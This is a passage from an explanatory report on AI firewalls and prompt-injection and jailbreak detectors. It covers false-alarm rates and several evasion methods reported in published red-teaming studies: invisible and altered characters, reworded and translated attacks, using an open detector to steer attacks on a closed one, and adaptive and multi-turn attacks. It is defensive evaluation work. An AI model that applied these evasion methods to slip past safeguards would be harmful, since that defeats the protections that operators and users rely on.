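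On jailbreaks, the specialised detectors raised too many false alarms. Lakera Guard caught the most attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Among general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of attacks and flagged 15.9% of harmless prompts, while the newer GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% and flagged 12.5%. Waibl and colleagues found that the general-purpose models' median response time on this task was 37 times that of the specialised detectors. The proprietary general-purpose models also cost 10 to 100 times as much.

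Part of Lakera's 81.9% reflects a disagreement about what a detector should flag. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request in jailbreak wording as harmless because they want to measure whether a system recognises harmful intent. A company that wants an alert whenever someone uses jailbreak wording, even to ask for a recipe, would count many of those "false" alarms as correct. A company whose staff discuss or test such attacks would agree with the researchers.

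Lakera Guard's results also show how much a false positive rate depends on the harmless texts used in the test. Li and colleagues found that it caught 95.3% of their attacks, the same as its detection rate for jailbreaks in BELLS-O, but it flagged only 12.7% of their harmless texts, a lower share than in BELLS-O.

The specialised detectors PIGuard and Lakera Guard caught far more prompt injections than the best general-purpose model, which caught only 69.2%. This reversed the ranking for jailbreaks. The comparison probably understates what general-purpose models can do, because Waibl and colleagues asked them to look for harm, and an injection need not look harmful. The two datasets date from 2023 and 2024, so developers of specialised detectors may also have used them for training. Lakera Guard's detection rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than PIGuard's, but it raised 48 times as many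 false alarms.

Newer or larger general-purpose models weren't usually better at catching attacks. In five of six pairs from the same model family, the newer or larger model had a lower false positive rate, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, caught about the same share of jailbreaks as Sonnet 4.5 (77.7% against 76.6%), but its false positive rate was 14.4%, down from 25.6%.

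A product with a good average score can still offer almost no protection against a particular technique, and an attacker needs only one that works. When attacks used one technique for disguising text, the median system caught only 11.6% of them, and 17 of the 19 systems caught fewer than half.

Waibl and colleagues found a further problem in their first run. A small model from the French company Mistral scored 97% and led by a wide margin, but another Mistral model had generated some of the test texts. The researchers suspected that these texts contained statistical traces that a related model could detect. They used a different model to rephrase the 380 synthetic harmful requests, and the Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Vendors who use one family of models to build both the detector and the test could unintentionally inflate their results in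 this way.

The number of prompts can overstate the sample size here too. One jailbreak collection has 9,069 prompts, but they come from only 11 original requests. Only one of those is harmless, so the false positive rate depends on a single sentence repeated with different text around it. Waibl and colleagues ran the jailbreak and injection tests only once. They tested no attacks spread over several messages, no assistants that use tools and no real traffic, and they didn't let an attacker adjust a prompt in response to a verdict.

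### How many alarms are real

An actual product can also raise far more false alarms than real ones, as the imaginary detector did earlier. By DKnownAI Guard's own figures, it catches 96.5% of attacks and passes 90.4% of harmless inputs. If a company received 100,000 requests, of which 100 were attacks, the product would catch about 97 attacks. It would also flag 9.6% of the 99,900 harmless requests, or about 9,590, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

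In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When attacks are rare, *f* matters much more than *d*. Raising the detection rate from 96.5% to 100% would add three or four real alarms in this example but would not reduce the 9,590 false ones. At one minute per alarm, staff would need about 160 hours to review them all. If the product blocked flagged requests automatically, nearly one in ten harmless requests would fail.

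The example is too pessimistic about ordinary traffic because the 90.4% comes from Li and colleagues' borderline texts. The next table uses the same 100,000 requests and detection rate, and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 9,590 | 1% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.3% | 300 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the product can wrongly flag only about one harmless request in a thousand. The share of real alarms also depends on how common attacks are, so it will be higher for a public chatbot that strangers constantly try to manipulate than for an internal assistant with the same firewall.

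### Estimating errors on a company's own traffic

A buyer can estimate the false positive rate by running the firewall in logging mode on real requests for a few weeks. If attacks are rare, the share of requests flagged is a good estimate. In the example above, the firewall flags 9.7% of all requests, and the actual false positive rate is 9.6%. Staff can then review a random sample of the alarms to estimate what share are real attacks. If they find two attacks among 200 alarms, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

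The miss rate is much harder to measure this way. In the example, the firewall passes about 90,300 requests, and only three or four of them are attacks. A reviewer would have to read about 26,000 of those requests to expect to find one miss.

Planting attacks in a test copy of the application is more practical, at every point where real text enters, including documents and tool results. If the firewall catches all of 300 varied attacks, the upper 95% limit on its miss rate for that kind of attack is about 1%. The buyer should write or commission at least some of the attacks for its own application instead of relying on public ones. A second detector from another vendor can also flag suspicious requests that the firewall passed, though it won't find attacks that both products miss.

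Privacy rules or contracts may forbid staff to read the requests. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a paper by three Microsoft researchers, proposes a method for this situation. The researchers run a firewall's detector on public texts with known labels and record whether each verdict is right. They then train a second model on these records to estimate, from a text and the detector's verdict, the probability that the verdict is correct. The company can run this second model on private traffic without anyone reading it. The method needs only verdicts from the detector, so it also works with a product whose internals are secret.

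Faulkner and colleagues tested whether a second model could judge if a detector's verdict was right. They used 13 public datasets, each time holding one back to imitate unfamiliar traffic, and three open detectors as stand-ins for commercial ones. Averaged over the datasets, the detectors' verdicts were right 58%, 68% and 69% of the time. The best versions of the second model, which used GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples, correctly judged whether a verdict was right 84%, 79% and 83% of the time.

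With the weakest detector, two of the GPT-5.4 versions did better on 11 of the 13 datasets than trusting every detector verdict would have. One of the two exceptions was OpenOrca, the only dataset made up entirely of harmless texts and probably the closest to ordinary business traffic. A detector is right so often on those texts that trusting it leaves little room for improvement.

CorrectGuard also doesn't give a buyer a reliable error rate. The buyer would have to average its estimated probabilities, which even in the best case differed from the actual share of correct verdicts by about 20 percentage points. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using it to rank verdicts. By keeping only those with the highest scores, they could accept between 24% and 36% of all verdicts, depending on the detector, with no more than 10% of those wrong. The rest could go to a slower and more accurate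 check.

Some companies can't let even a second model read the text. For them, Faulkner and colleagues tried replacing each text with a numerical representation that had noise deliberately added, but this lost much of the useful information. At the same 10% limit on errors, they could accept 14% of one detector's verdicts and less than 2% of the verdicts from the other two.

A company that allows limited human review could use CorrectGuard's ranking to look for missed attacks. Reviewers would start with the passed requests rated most likely to be mistakes, and should find missed attacks with less reading than if they checked a random sample. They couldn't calculate the overall miss rate from the failures they found this way.

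## What happens when attack text is altered

A detector that catches an attack in a fixed-set test may miss the same attack after someone rewords it or changes how its characters are stored. Researchers measure this weakness by running a set of attacks through a detector, altering them and running them again. The rise in the miss rate shows how much the detector relied on the original form of the text.

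### One text, two readings

An AI firewall can protect a model only if its detector processes text roughly as the model does. The two are usually different networks, often from different companies. Each depends on a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and tokenizers can treat unusual characters differently. If the detector's tokenizer drops a character that the model's tokenizer keeps, the detector classifies a different text from the one the model receives.

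Mindgard's *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts* attributes the complete success of some alterations against several detectors to the tokenizer, which removed the attack before the detector could classify it. More training examples wouldn't fix this, because the attack never reaches the part of the detector that learns from them.

The two networks are also trained on different text. A large language model is trained on a vast range of text, including misspellings, odd formatting and many languages, so it can often interpret damaged sentences. A detector is usually much smaller and trained on a narrower collection of attacks and harmless texts. The model can therefore still interpret some altered attacks that no longer resemble anything the detector has learned to flag.

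People don't reliably notice the alteration either. In the earlier example, the employee could open the supplier's contract and see nothing strange, because a screen doesn't show everything in a file.

### Changes to characters

Some alterations keep the words but change how a computer encodes or displays their characters. If a detector misses an attack after such a change, its training data probably contained few texts altered that way, and the product didn't restore the text to its usual form first.

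In 2024 Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, tried five changes of this kind on Microsoft's Prompt Shields. According to Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the detector correctly labelled 89.03% of a set of unaltered jailbreaks. Four of the changes cut its accuracy by between 78.24% and 100%, and the fifth raised it by 12.32%. These must be relative changes, since accuracy can't fall by 100 percentage points from 89%, and a relative rise of 12.32% would take 89.03% to 100%. The detector may have treated the fifth change itself as a sign of an attack. Two changes from the same family can therefore have opposite effects, and an average over the family may not describe either one.

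Mindgard also tested Microsoft's separate filter for harmful content, and character changes cut its accuracy by between 83.05% and 100%. The 90% starting accuracy that Mindgard reports for this filter is less useful than it looks, because 891 of the 1,000 test texts were harmless and a filter that passed everything would have scored 89.1%.

The usual fix is to convert text to a standard form before inspecting it. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines rules for merging different encodings of the same character. A developer can add rules that remove invisible characters and replace lookalikes. The conversion takes little computing power and always gives the same result for the same input. AWS says invisible characters could be used for prompt injection and describes ways to protect an application in ordinary code.

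The application should clean the text once and send the cleaned version to both the detector and the model. If the firewall cleans only its own copy, the model still receives whatever was removed but the detector doesn't, which is the same mismatch that a tokenizer creates when it drops characters.

Cleaning can also damage legitimate text. Some writing systems need invisible characters to join or separate letters correctly, and replacing lookalike characters can corrupt names in other alphabets. A company that works in several languages should test the cleaning on a sample of its own documents before enforcing it. Where cleaning would do too much damage, the application can leave the text unchanged and send unusual characters for review.

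Converting text to a standard form also can't undo every disguise. Text in cipher, for example, can consist entirely of ordinary characters, which leaves the cleaning software nothing to correct. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation now lists "encoding attacks" as a class that its product recognises, including character transformations, ciphers and other variations of natural language.

### Changes of wording

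Other alterations replace, add or rearrange words but keep the meaning. A detector that misses the reworded attack has learned to associate attacks more with particular words than with the instruction they express. Training tends to cause this because the network learns whatever best separates attacks from harmless texts in its examples. If a phrase appears almost only in the harmless examples, it can lower the score of any text that contains it, including an attack.

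In *EchoGram*, Schulz and Yeung (2025) found short sequences of text, many of them meaningless, that changed a detector's verdict when added to an attack. Both work for HiddenLayer, a security company that makes its own detector. They attribute the weakness to training data in which such sequences are unevenly divided between attacks and harmless texts. The weakness affected an older version of HiddenLayer's detector, an unnamed commercial detector and the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, an open detector. The sequences that worked on the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, also worked on a version with 4 billion. Schulz and Yeung take this as a sign that the fault lies in the training rather than the network's small size.

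The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard was among the best systems on harmful requests in Waibl and colleagues' comparison. Schulz and Yeung don't report testing that version, but the same family can evidently do well on a fixed test set and still have this kind of weakness. The high score therefore doesn't show that the 8-billion-parameter version can handle altered text.

Schulz and Yeung also found sequences that made a detector flag harmless text. An attacker could use these to flood a security team with false alarms, which already outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Their article gives examples but no overall success rate and no reply from the affected vendors, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

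Translating an attack also changes its wording. Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, tested LlamaFirewall, a free set of safeguards from Meta that includes the detector Prompt Guard 2. Half of Trendyol's 100 attacks got through, according to Cyber Security News' *Meta's Llama Firewall Bypassed Using Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. Some were in Turkish and others had altered characters. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 40% to 60%. The article doesn't report how many would have passed in plain English, so the effect of the alterations is unknown.

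Cyber Security News concludes that the firewall relies largely on English keywords and exact matches. That seems unlikely for Prompt Guard 2, a trained classifier. Gaps in its training data would produce the same result. Trendyol reported its findings to Meta on 5 May 2025. Meta closed the report as "informative" on 3 June and paid no reward. Claremont Graduate University's *When the Firewall Fails* (2025), a student's account of the test, advises developers to convert text to a standard form and to test in several languages.

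Microsoft acknowledges the same limitation in Prompt Shields. It trained and tested the product's detectors on eight languages (Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish) and warns that quality may vary in others. A company with Turkish or Polish suppliers therefore can't assume that a result from an English test applies to those suppliers' documents.

The fix for this family is better training data. A vendor can add reworded and translated attacks, along with harmless texts that contain the same phrases as the attacks, so that those phrases alone no longer determine the verdict. This fix will always be less complete than the one for characters, because software can convert many encodings of a letter into one but cannot reduce every sentence with the same meaning to a single sentence. Retraining can also raise the false positive rate, so the vendor or the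 buyer has to measure it again afterwards.

A language model used as a judge may cope better with new wording because it has learned from far more text, but it can also be manipulated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Discover Major Security Gaps in LLM Guardrails* reports that in March 2026, researchers at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, got such judges to approve content that broke the rules.

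### How much alteration adds to the miss rate

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested both families on six detectors: Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, Meta's Prompt Guard, Nvidia's NeMo Guard, Vijil's Prompt Injection and two versions of a detector from Protect AI. They altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks with 12 character-level and eight word-level methods. Four of the five authors work for Mindgard, and all five have posts at Lancaster University.

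An attack counted as successful if the detector labelled the altered text harmless, so the attack success rates in this study are miss rates.

Azure Prompt Shield missed about 41% of unaltered injections, and Protect AI v2 missed about 16%. With character changes, the average success rate for injections was 71.98% against Azure Prompt Shield and 20.26% against Protect AI v2. With word changes, the averages were 62.91% and 67.87%. Given the misses on unaltered text, these averages don't measure the effect of the alterations alone.

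The table shows the increase over those starting rates. Its last column divides that increase by the share of attacks the detector originally caught. Both figures are net, because an alteration can also make a detector catch an attack it had missed.

| Detector | Change | Missed before | Missed after | Added by alteration | Share of earlier catches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | Characters | About 41% | 71.98% | About 31 points | About 53% |
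| Azure Prompt Shield | Words | About 41% | 62.91% | About 22 points | About 37% |
| Protect AI v2 | Characters | About 16% | 20.26% | About 4 points | About 5% |
| Protect AI v2 | Words | About 16% | 67.87% | About 52 points | About 62% |

The two detectors have similar miss rates after word changes, but for different reasons. Azure Prompt Shield already missed many of the unaltered injections, while Protect AI v2 caught most of them but lost more than half of those catches after rewording. Protect AI v2 lost few catches to character changes, so a detector can resist one type of change and remain weak against the other. A vendor that has fixed only the handling of characters still has to address word changes.

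The increases are approximate because the starting rates correspond to whole numbers out of 650 prompts and the later rates to whole numbers out of 476. If the 476 prompts came from the 650, their starting rate could be higher or lower than the one in the table. It could be anywhere from about 19% to 56% for Azure Prompt Shield and from zero to about 22% for Protect AI v2. Even at 56%, character changes would have added about 16 points for Azure. For Protect AI v2, word changes would still have added at least 46 points, but the four-point increase from character changes could disappear.

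Hackett and colleagues treated Azure Prompt Shield as a black box but had white-box access to the open detectors. Word-level methods work better when the attacker can see which words affect the score, so this difference in access may also explain part of the gap between 22 and 52 points. These methods try successive changes to a prompt, so the test is already partly adaptive.

As in Waibl and colleagues' comparison, results varied widely between methods, which the averages don't show. Mindgard reports that at least one character-level method evaded both Azure Prompt Shield and Protect AI v2 every time. If that was true of the injections, the other 11 methods evaded Protect AI v2 only about 13% of the time on average, slightly less often than it missed unaltered injections. The typical character change would then not have helped the attacker, but one method would have been enough to defeat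 the detector. A buyer should therefore ask for each method's result.

### Using an open detector against a closed one

Hackett and colleagues also tested whether an open detector can help an attacker evade a closed one. They used an open detector to estimate which words in a prompt mattered most, then used those estimates to choose what to change in prompts for Azure Prompt Shield.

With help from the open detector, the number of successful injection prompts for one word-level method rose from 300 to 338 out of 476, or from 63% to 71%. Hackett and colleagues report this gain of eight percentage points as 12.7% because they express gains as relative changes. The rates without the detector's help average about 63.8% in this comparison, against the 62.91% they give for the main test, but that difference is much smaller than the gain.

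For jailbreaks, the gains were between one and three prompts out of 78. Each prompt changes the result by only 1.3 percentage points, so these gains are weak evidence that the technique helps with jailbreaks at all.

The result for injections still matters to buyers because it means a vendor can't rely entirely on keeping its detector secret. A likely explanation is that different detectors learn similar cues from similar data. Schulz and Yeung note that developers often take attack examples from public competitions and public jailbreak collections. Two detectors trained on the same collections could give weight to the same words. A company that adds an open detector to a commercial one may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

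But the effect was modest. The unaided method had already succeeded with 300 of the injections, and it still failed on 138 with help. Hackett and colleagues tested only one closed commercial product, a limit they acknowledge, so the size of the gain against other products is unknown.

### Whether the altered attack still works

An altered attack is harmless if the model can no longer follow it. Hackett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't rigorously measure whether their altered prompts still worked on a model. In its own summary of the study, Mindgard more confidently describes the altered text as still readable to language models. That is probably true of many of the prompts, but the study doesn't show what share.

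The 71.98% for Azure Prompt Shield is therefore an upper limit on how often those attacks would have succeeded against an application that relied on it. If a model could follow only half of the altered injections that got past the detector, about 36% of the attacks would remain a threat. That is fewer than the 41% that passed unaltered, assuming the model could follow all of those. Altering the text helps an attacker only if it increases the share of attacks that both evade the detector and still work on the model.

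Unit 42's *Open, Closed and Broken*, published in March 2026, shows how far apart the two measures can be. Unit 42 used software to make 100 variants of each of four questions about building weapons, then gave them to a content filter and three language models, none of which it names. A variant succeeded against the filter if the filter labeled it "harmless", and against a language model if the answer contained the harmful information.

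| System | What counts as success | Successful variants out of 100, by question |
|---|---|---|
| Open content filter | Labelled harmless | 97 to 99 |
| Closed language model | Harmful answer | 5, 8, 16 and 90 |
| First open language model | Harmful answer | 1 to 4 |
| Second open language model | Harmful answer | 20 to 75 |

The filter stopped almost none of the variants, but a company that used it in front of the first open model would have seen at most four harmful answers per 100 variants, because the model itself refused or failed to answer the rest. With the closed model, the number of harmful answers depended heavily on the question. The filter's miss rate did not reflect this difference, because it barely changed between questions.

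Some of the filter's apparent mistakes may also be correct, because the software changed the questions at random and a question that no longer makes sense is arguably harmless. This can't explain most of the result for the question with 90 harmful answers, since nearly all of those variants evidently remained intelligible to the closed model. Unit 42 doesn't report how the filter labelled the original questions, so the effect of the alterations on the filter's miss rate is unknown.

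These are jailbreaks, and a detector may be able to recognise the harmful words in them. Unit 42 argues that requests outside an application's purpose are harder to catch because they can look harmless in isolation. An instruction in a contract to send a copy to another address is hard to catch for the same reason. Unit 42's parent company sells an AI firewall, which Unit 42 recommends in the article. Because the models are unnamed, their developers have not responded, and nobody can repeat the test on the same systems.

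In 2024, Unit 42 tested an earlier release from one of the model families, about four versions before the current one, and found similar evasion rates. Unit 42 says this was not a controlled comparison, but the result is still a reason to doubt that newer models automatically resist altered text better.

### Disclosure, fixes and later versions

Mindgard discovered the weakness in Microsoft's products in February 2024. It reported the problem with the harmful-content filter on 4 March, and Microsoft acknowledged the report three days later. Mindgard reported the Prompt Shields problem on 6 June. Microsoft rated the severity as moderate and said it was working on fixes. According to Mindgard, the disclosure process ended on 18 June, and Microsoft had introduced stronger mitigations by October.

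Mindgard's account gives no miss rate measured after those changes. The 2025 study's publication date doesn't show which version of the cloud service each experiment reached, so the study alone can't supply that rate. Disclosure to the six detectors' developers ended in April 2025, and all of them agreed to publication. Microsoft and Nvidia acknowledged the problems.

Microsoft has since renamed the service that contained Prompt Shields to Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane, according to its *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025). Microsoft says it regularly adds defences as new types of attack appear. In late 2024, it announced in *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* that it planned to withdraw the older versions of the programming interface. A customer can't tell from the interface's version number which detector is behind it, or whether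 that detector still has the weaknesses that Mindgard reported.

Meta replaced Prompt Guard with Prompt Guard 2, which missed 50% of the attacks in Trendyol's test. That figure can't be compared directly with the older detector's results because the attacks were different, but the test shows that Prompt Guard 2 was still vulnerable to altered characters and other languages. Protect AI v2 also replaced an earlier version, and it missed most of the attacks it had previously caught when Hackett and colleagues changed the wording.

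The 2025 percentages are good evidence that this kind of detector has a weakness, but they are a poor guide to the products a customer could buy in October 2026. Measuring the current weakness would require new attacks, because Mindgard has published its original and altered prompts and vendors may have trained on them. A tester would have to run each new attack in both forms, then check which of the prompts the detector missed are still followed by the customer's own model.

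## What happens when the attacker adapts

A real attacker who fails can try again and use the product's response to decide what to change. Adaptive tests imitate this, and AI firewalls and most other defences against prompt injection perform much worse on them than on tests that use a fixed set of attacks.

### Why a fixed list doesn't predict the outcome

A miss rate from a fixed test set is an average over attacks that people wrote before the test, often with other products in mind. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and can learn from each failed attempt what to try next. An adaptive test measures how hard it is to find an attack that works.

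In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that protects browser agents, which are AI systems that read web pages and act on them for a user. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, an AI company. The detector blocked 94.53% of pages that contained injections in their original wording. The researchers then used software to revise each injection after every failure, based on what the agent had done. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted in a test environment.

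| Attempts allowed | Success without the detector | Success with the detector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% | About 19 points |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% | About 9 points |

The detector still helped, but its benefit halved when the attacker had 64 attempts instead of eight. A buyer who knew only the 94.53% figure would probably not have expected most attacks to succeed within eight attempts.

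### What an adaptive test must state

The result of an adaptive test means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual success rate counts an attack the same whether it took one query or the whole budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) instead reports the share of scenarios that withstood the first *k* attempts, which lets readers compare tests at the same *k*. The attempts also have to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced, because sending one text 100 times to a system that always gives the same response amounts to a single attempt.

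Testers should also state what feedback the attacker receives, such as a verdict, a score, the model's answer or a full record of the agent's actions.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter just as much. MELON, a research defence, runs the model a second time with a substitute request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. In one test, an automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% of the time with the full design. Real attackers may have such knowledge too. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) notes that one vendor, TypeSafe, publishes the questions and thresholds it recommends for its detector.

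Testers should decide in advance when to stop, for example at the first success or after 800 queries, whichever comes first. If they stop when they run out of ideas, a good result for the firewall may only show that they gave up early.

### Detectors against an adaptive attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the source of the MELON result, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Google sells Model Armor, one of the products they broke.

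Nasr and colleagues used automated search, in which software proposes and revises attacks, and human red-teaming, in which people try to break the defence by hand. More than 500 people took part in the red-teaming, competing for $20,000 in prizes.

Four of the 12 defences were detectors. Three were open models, and the fourth was Model Armor, the only commercial AI firewall in the study. The researchers tested them in a simulated workplace where an assistant uses tools such as email. An attack succeeded if the assistant carried out the attacker's task, so the success rates measure simulated harm, not missed detections. The automated search could use up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios. The table compares this search with a single attack template written in advance.

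| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector. A tester who used only that attack would have concluded that the model needed no protection, yet the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

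Model Armor lowered the adaptive success rate by 10 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19 with GPT-5 Mini, but most attacks still succeeded. Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since Nasr and colleagues ran one search per scenario and note that results vary widely between runs. Chance could also explain Protect AI's apparently harmful effect on GPT-5 Mini. The researchers also left some tasks out of that detector's results.

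PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the assistant completed only 39% of its users' tasks with PIGuard in place, down from 74%. In Waibl and colleagues' comparison, PIGuard had flagged just 0.3% of harmless texts. The text an assistant reads while using tools is evidently harder to classify. PIGuard may have resisted attacks partly because it blocked so much.

The automated search received the detector's confidence score, which the public wouldn't normally see. The human competitors didn't get the score, but they could watch the assistant's reasoning and tool calls, which most attackers can't. Both methods were tried on 29 scenarios covering detectors and other defences. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The best individual who tried all 29 reached 75%, so the group's 100% success rate depended heavily on the number of people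 involved.

### Prompting and training defences

Detectors did no worse than the alternatives. Prompting defences add instructions or markers to the model's input. Nasr and colleagues tested two of these in the same simulated workplace, Spotlighting and "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The adaptive attack succeeded at least 95% of the time against both defences on three of the four models. On GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against sandwiching. The version of Spotlighting tested marks text with special characters, while Microsoft's product re-encodes documents and might perform differently.

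Training defences teach the model itself to resist attacks. Fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The adaptive attack succeeded every time against two other training defences, StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to training on a fixed collection of attacks, which teaches a model to resist those attacks but not new ones. Vendors who train detectors on known attacks face the same problem.

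### A filter that leaked nothing

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, found one defence that an adaptive attacker didn't break. They placed three secrets, including an access token, in a model's hidden instructions and had a second model try to extract them. The attacking model sent 10 prompts per round and used the responses to write the next 10. They ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, one with no defence.

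Six of the seven researchers work for Swept AI, which sells testing for AI systems, and the seventh is at the University of Michigan. The paper recommends Swept AI's tools, so the company benefits if readers conclude that short tests and built-in protections are inadequate.

Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A defence counted as broken once a response scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for leaked material, as a response containing all three secrets would.

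| Defence | Attacks sent by the round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Screening the input with rules and a language model | 390 |
| Telling the model to keep the secrets | 490 |
| Marking user text as data | 840 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 2,470 |
| Repeating the security rules at the end | 2,770 |
| Filtering the output in application code | Did not break |

Of these defences, input screening is the most like an AI firewall, and it broke first. But the researchers built it themselves and used the same model as judge and target, so the result is weak evidence about any commercial product. The table isn't a reliable ranking of the defences either, because one lucky attempt can decide when a defence breaks.

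Only one of the first 250 attacks against the repeated security rules leaked anything, and it revealed just a fragment of the instructions. A near-total leak came about 2,500 attacks later, so a tester who stopped at 250 would have missed it.

The output filter is ordinary software that blocks any response containing text from the hidden instructions. It leaked nothing, either alone or combined with the other defences. Deep and colleagues say this held across 15,000 attacks, but they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

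This filter suits a known secret because the application has the exact text to look for. The attacker can get the model to reveal a password, but the prompt can't change how the software compares two strings. Filtering the input is much harder because the filter must recognise every way of asking for the password.

However, the zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers measured leaks in almost the same way as the filter blocks them, by looking for exact matches. If the model had disclosed a secret in paraphrased or encoded form, the filter would have let it through and the researchers would not have counted it. The attacking model also had little reason to look for such leaks, since they earned no points. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss altered text.

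Most other harms have no exact text for a filter to match. In the earlier example, an injection makes the assistant email a contract to the wrong person. The message might contain nothing secret, and the application can't keep a list of every sentence that would be harmful in the wrong inbox. An output filter can be a useful layer, but it can't judge whether the employee wanted the email sent. A developer can also avoid the original problem by keeping passwords out of the model's instructions, as Deep and colleagues recommend.

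Their claim about defences that rely on the model also needs qualifying. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but no response scored above 0.1, and one complete secret would have scored 0.3. The attacks therefore extracted fragments of the instructions or the assistant's name, but none of the secrets word for word.

### Attacks spread over several messages

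An attacker can also adapt within a conversation, by rephrasing a refused request or working towards it in small steps. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared such attacks with single prompts on 15 commercial language models. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells an AI firewall, and Cisco uses the results in its summary to argue for protection outside the model.

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
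|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single prompts, though the gap is small enough to be chance, and clearly worse on multi-turn attacks. A company that chose between them on single-prompt results could pick the one that is weaker against multi-turn attacks. The single-prompt figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SC Media's report on the study.

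All three Amazon models did better against multi-turn attacks, so the two sets of attacks must differ in more than the number of messages. Also, the single-turn rate is a share of prompts, while the multi-turn rate is a share of attacks within conversations that averaged nearly five attacks each. GPT-5.4's ninefold increase therefore doesn't mean a conversation is nine times as dangerous as a prompt.

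Conley and Chang tested models without firewalls, so they didn't measure how many of these attacks a firewall would catch. Still, their results cast doubt on products that judge each message alone, such as Model Armor, because every step of a divided request can look harmless. Inspecting the model's answers may catch a harmful result at the end.

An application can work around this by sending the firewall the whole conversation each time, but this uses more tokens. For 20 messages of 100 tokens each, checking them separately takes 2,000 tokens, while checking the full conversation after each message takes 21,000. Longer texts may also change the false positive rate, so the buyer has to test the product on full conversations.

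### How small miss rates add up

Even a very low miss rate can become a high chance of failure if the attacker keeps trying. F5's product blocked 99.33% of the prompt injections in its commissioned test, a miss rate of 0.67%. If each attempt has the same miss rate *m* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

If a product misses 0.67% of attacks, the chance of at least one missed detection is about 6.5% after 10 attempts, 49% after 100 and 97% after 500. To keep that chance below 5% over 500 attempts, the product could miss only about one attack in 10,000. A missed detection does not necessarily lead to harm.

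Real attempts aren't independent, and this sometimes helps the defender. If a detector always gives the same verdict on the same text, resending a blocked prompt won't get it through. Language models' responses to the same text vary more. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested one small open model and estimated that resending a prompt 10 times had a 93.6% chance of success, compared with more than 99% for 10 independent attempts.

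The share of attackers who get through also grows more slowly with repeated attempts when some attackers are easier to catch than others. Suppose half of all attackers use techniques that a firewall never misses, and the other half use techniques that it misses 1.34% of the time. The average miss rate is still 0.67%, but after 500 attempts each, about 50% of the attackers would have got through, compared with 97% if the firewall missed every attacker's attempts 0.67% of the time.

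*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that success against language models rose with the number of attempts, roughly following a power law, which would let testers predict the result of a long attack from a short one. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the pattern is so regular, so buyers should be wary of a vendor who extrapolates from 10 attempts to 1,000.

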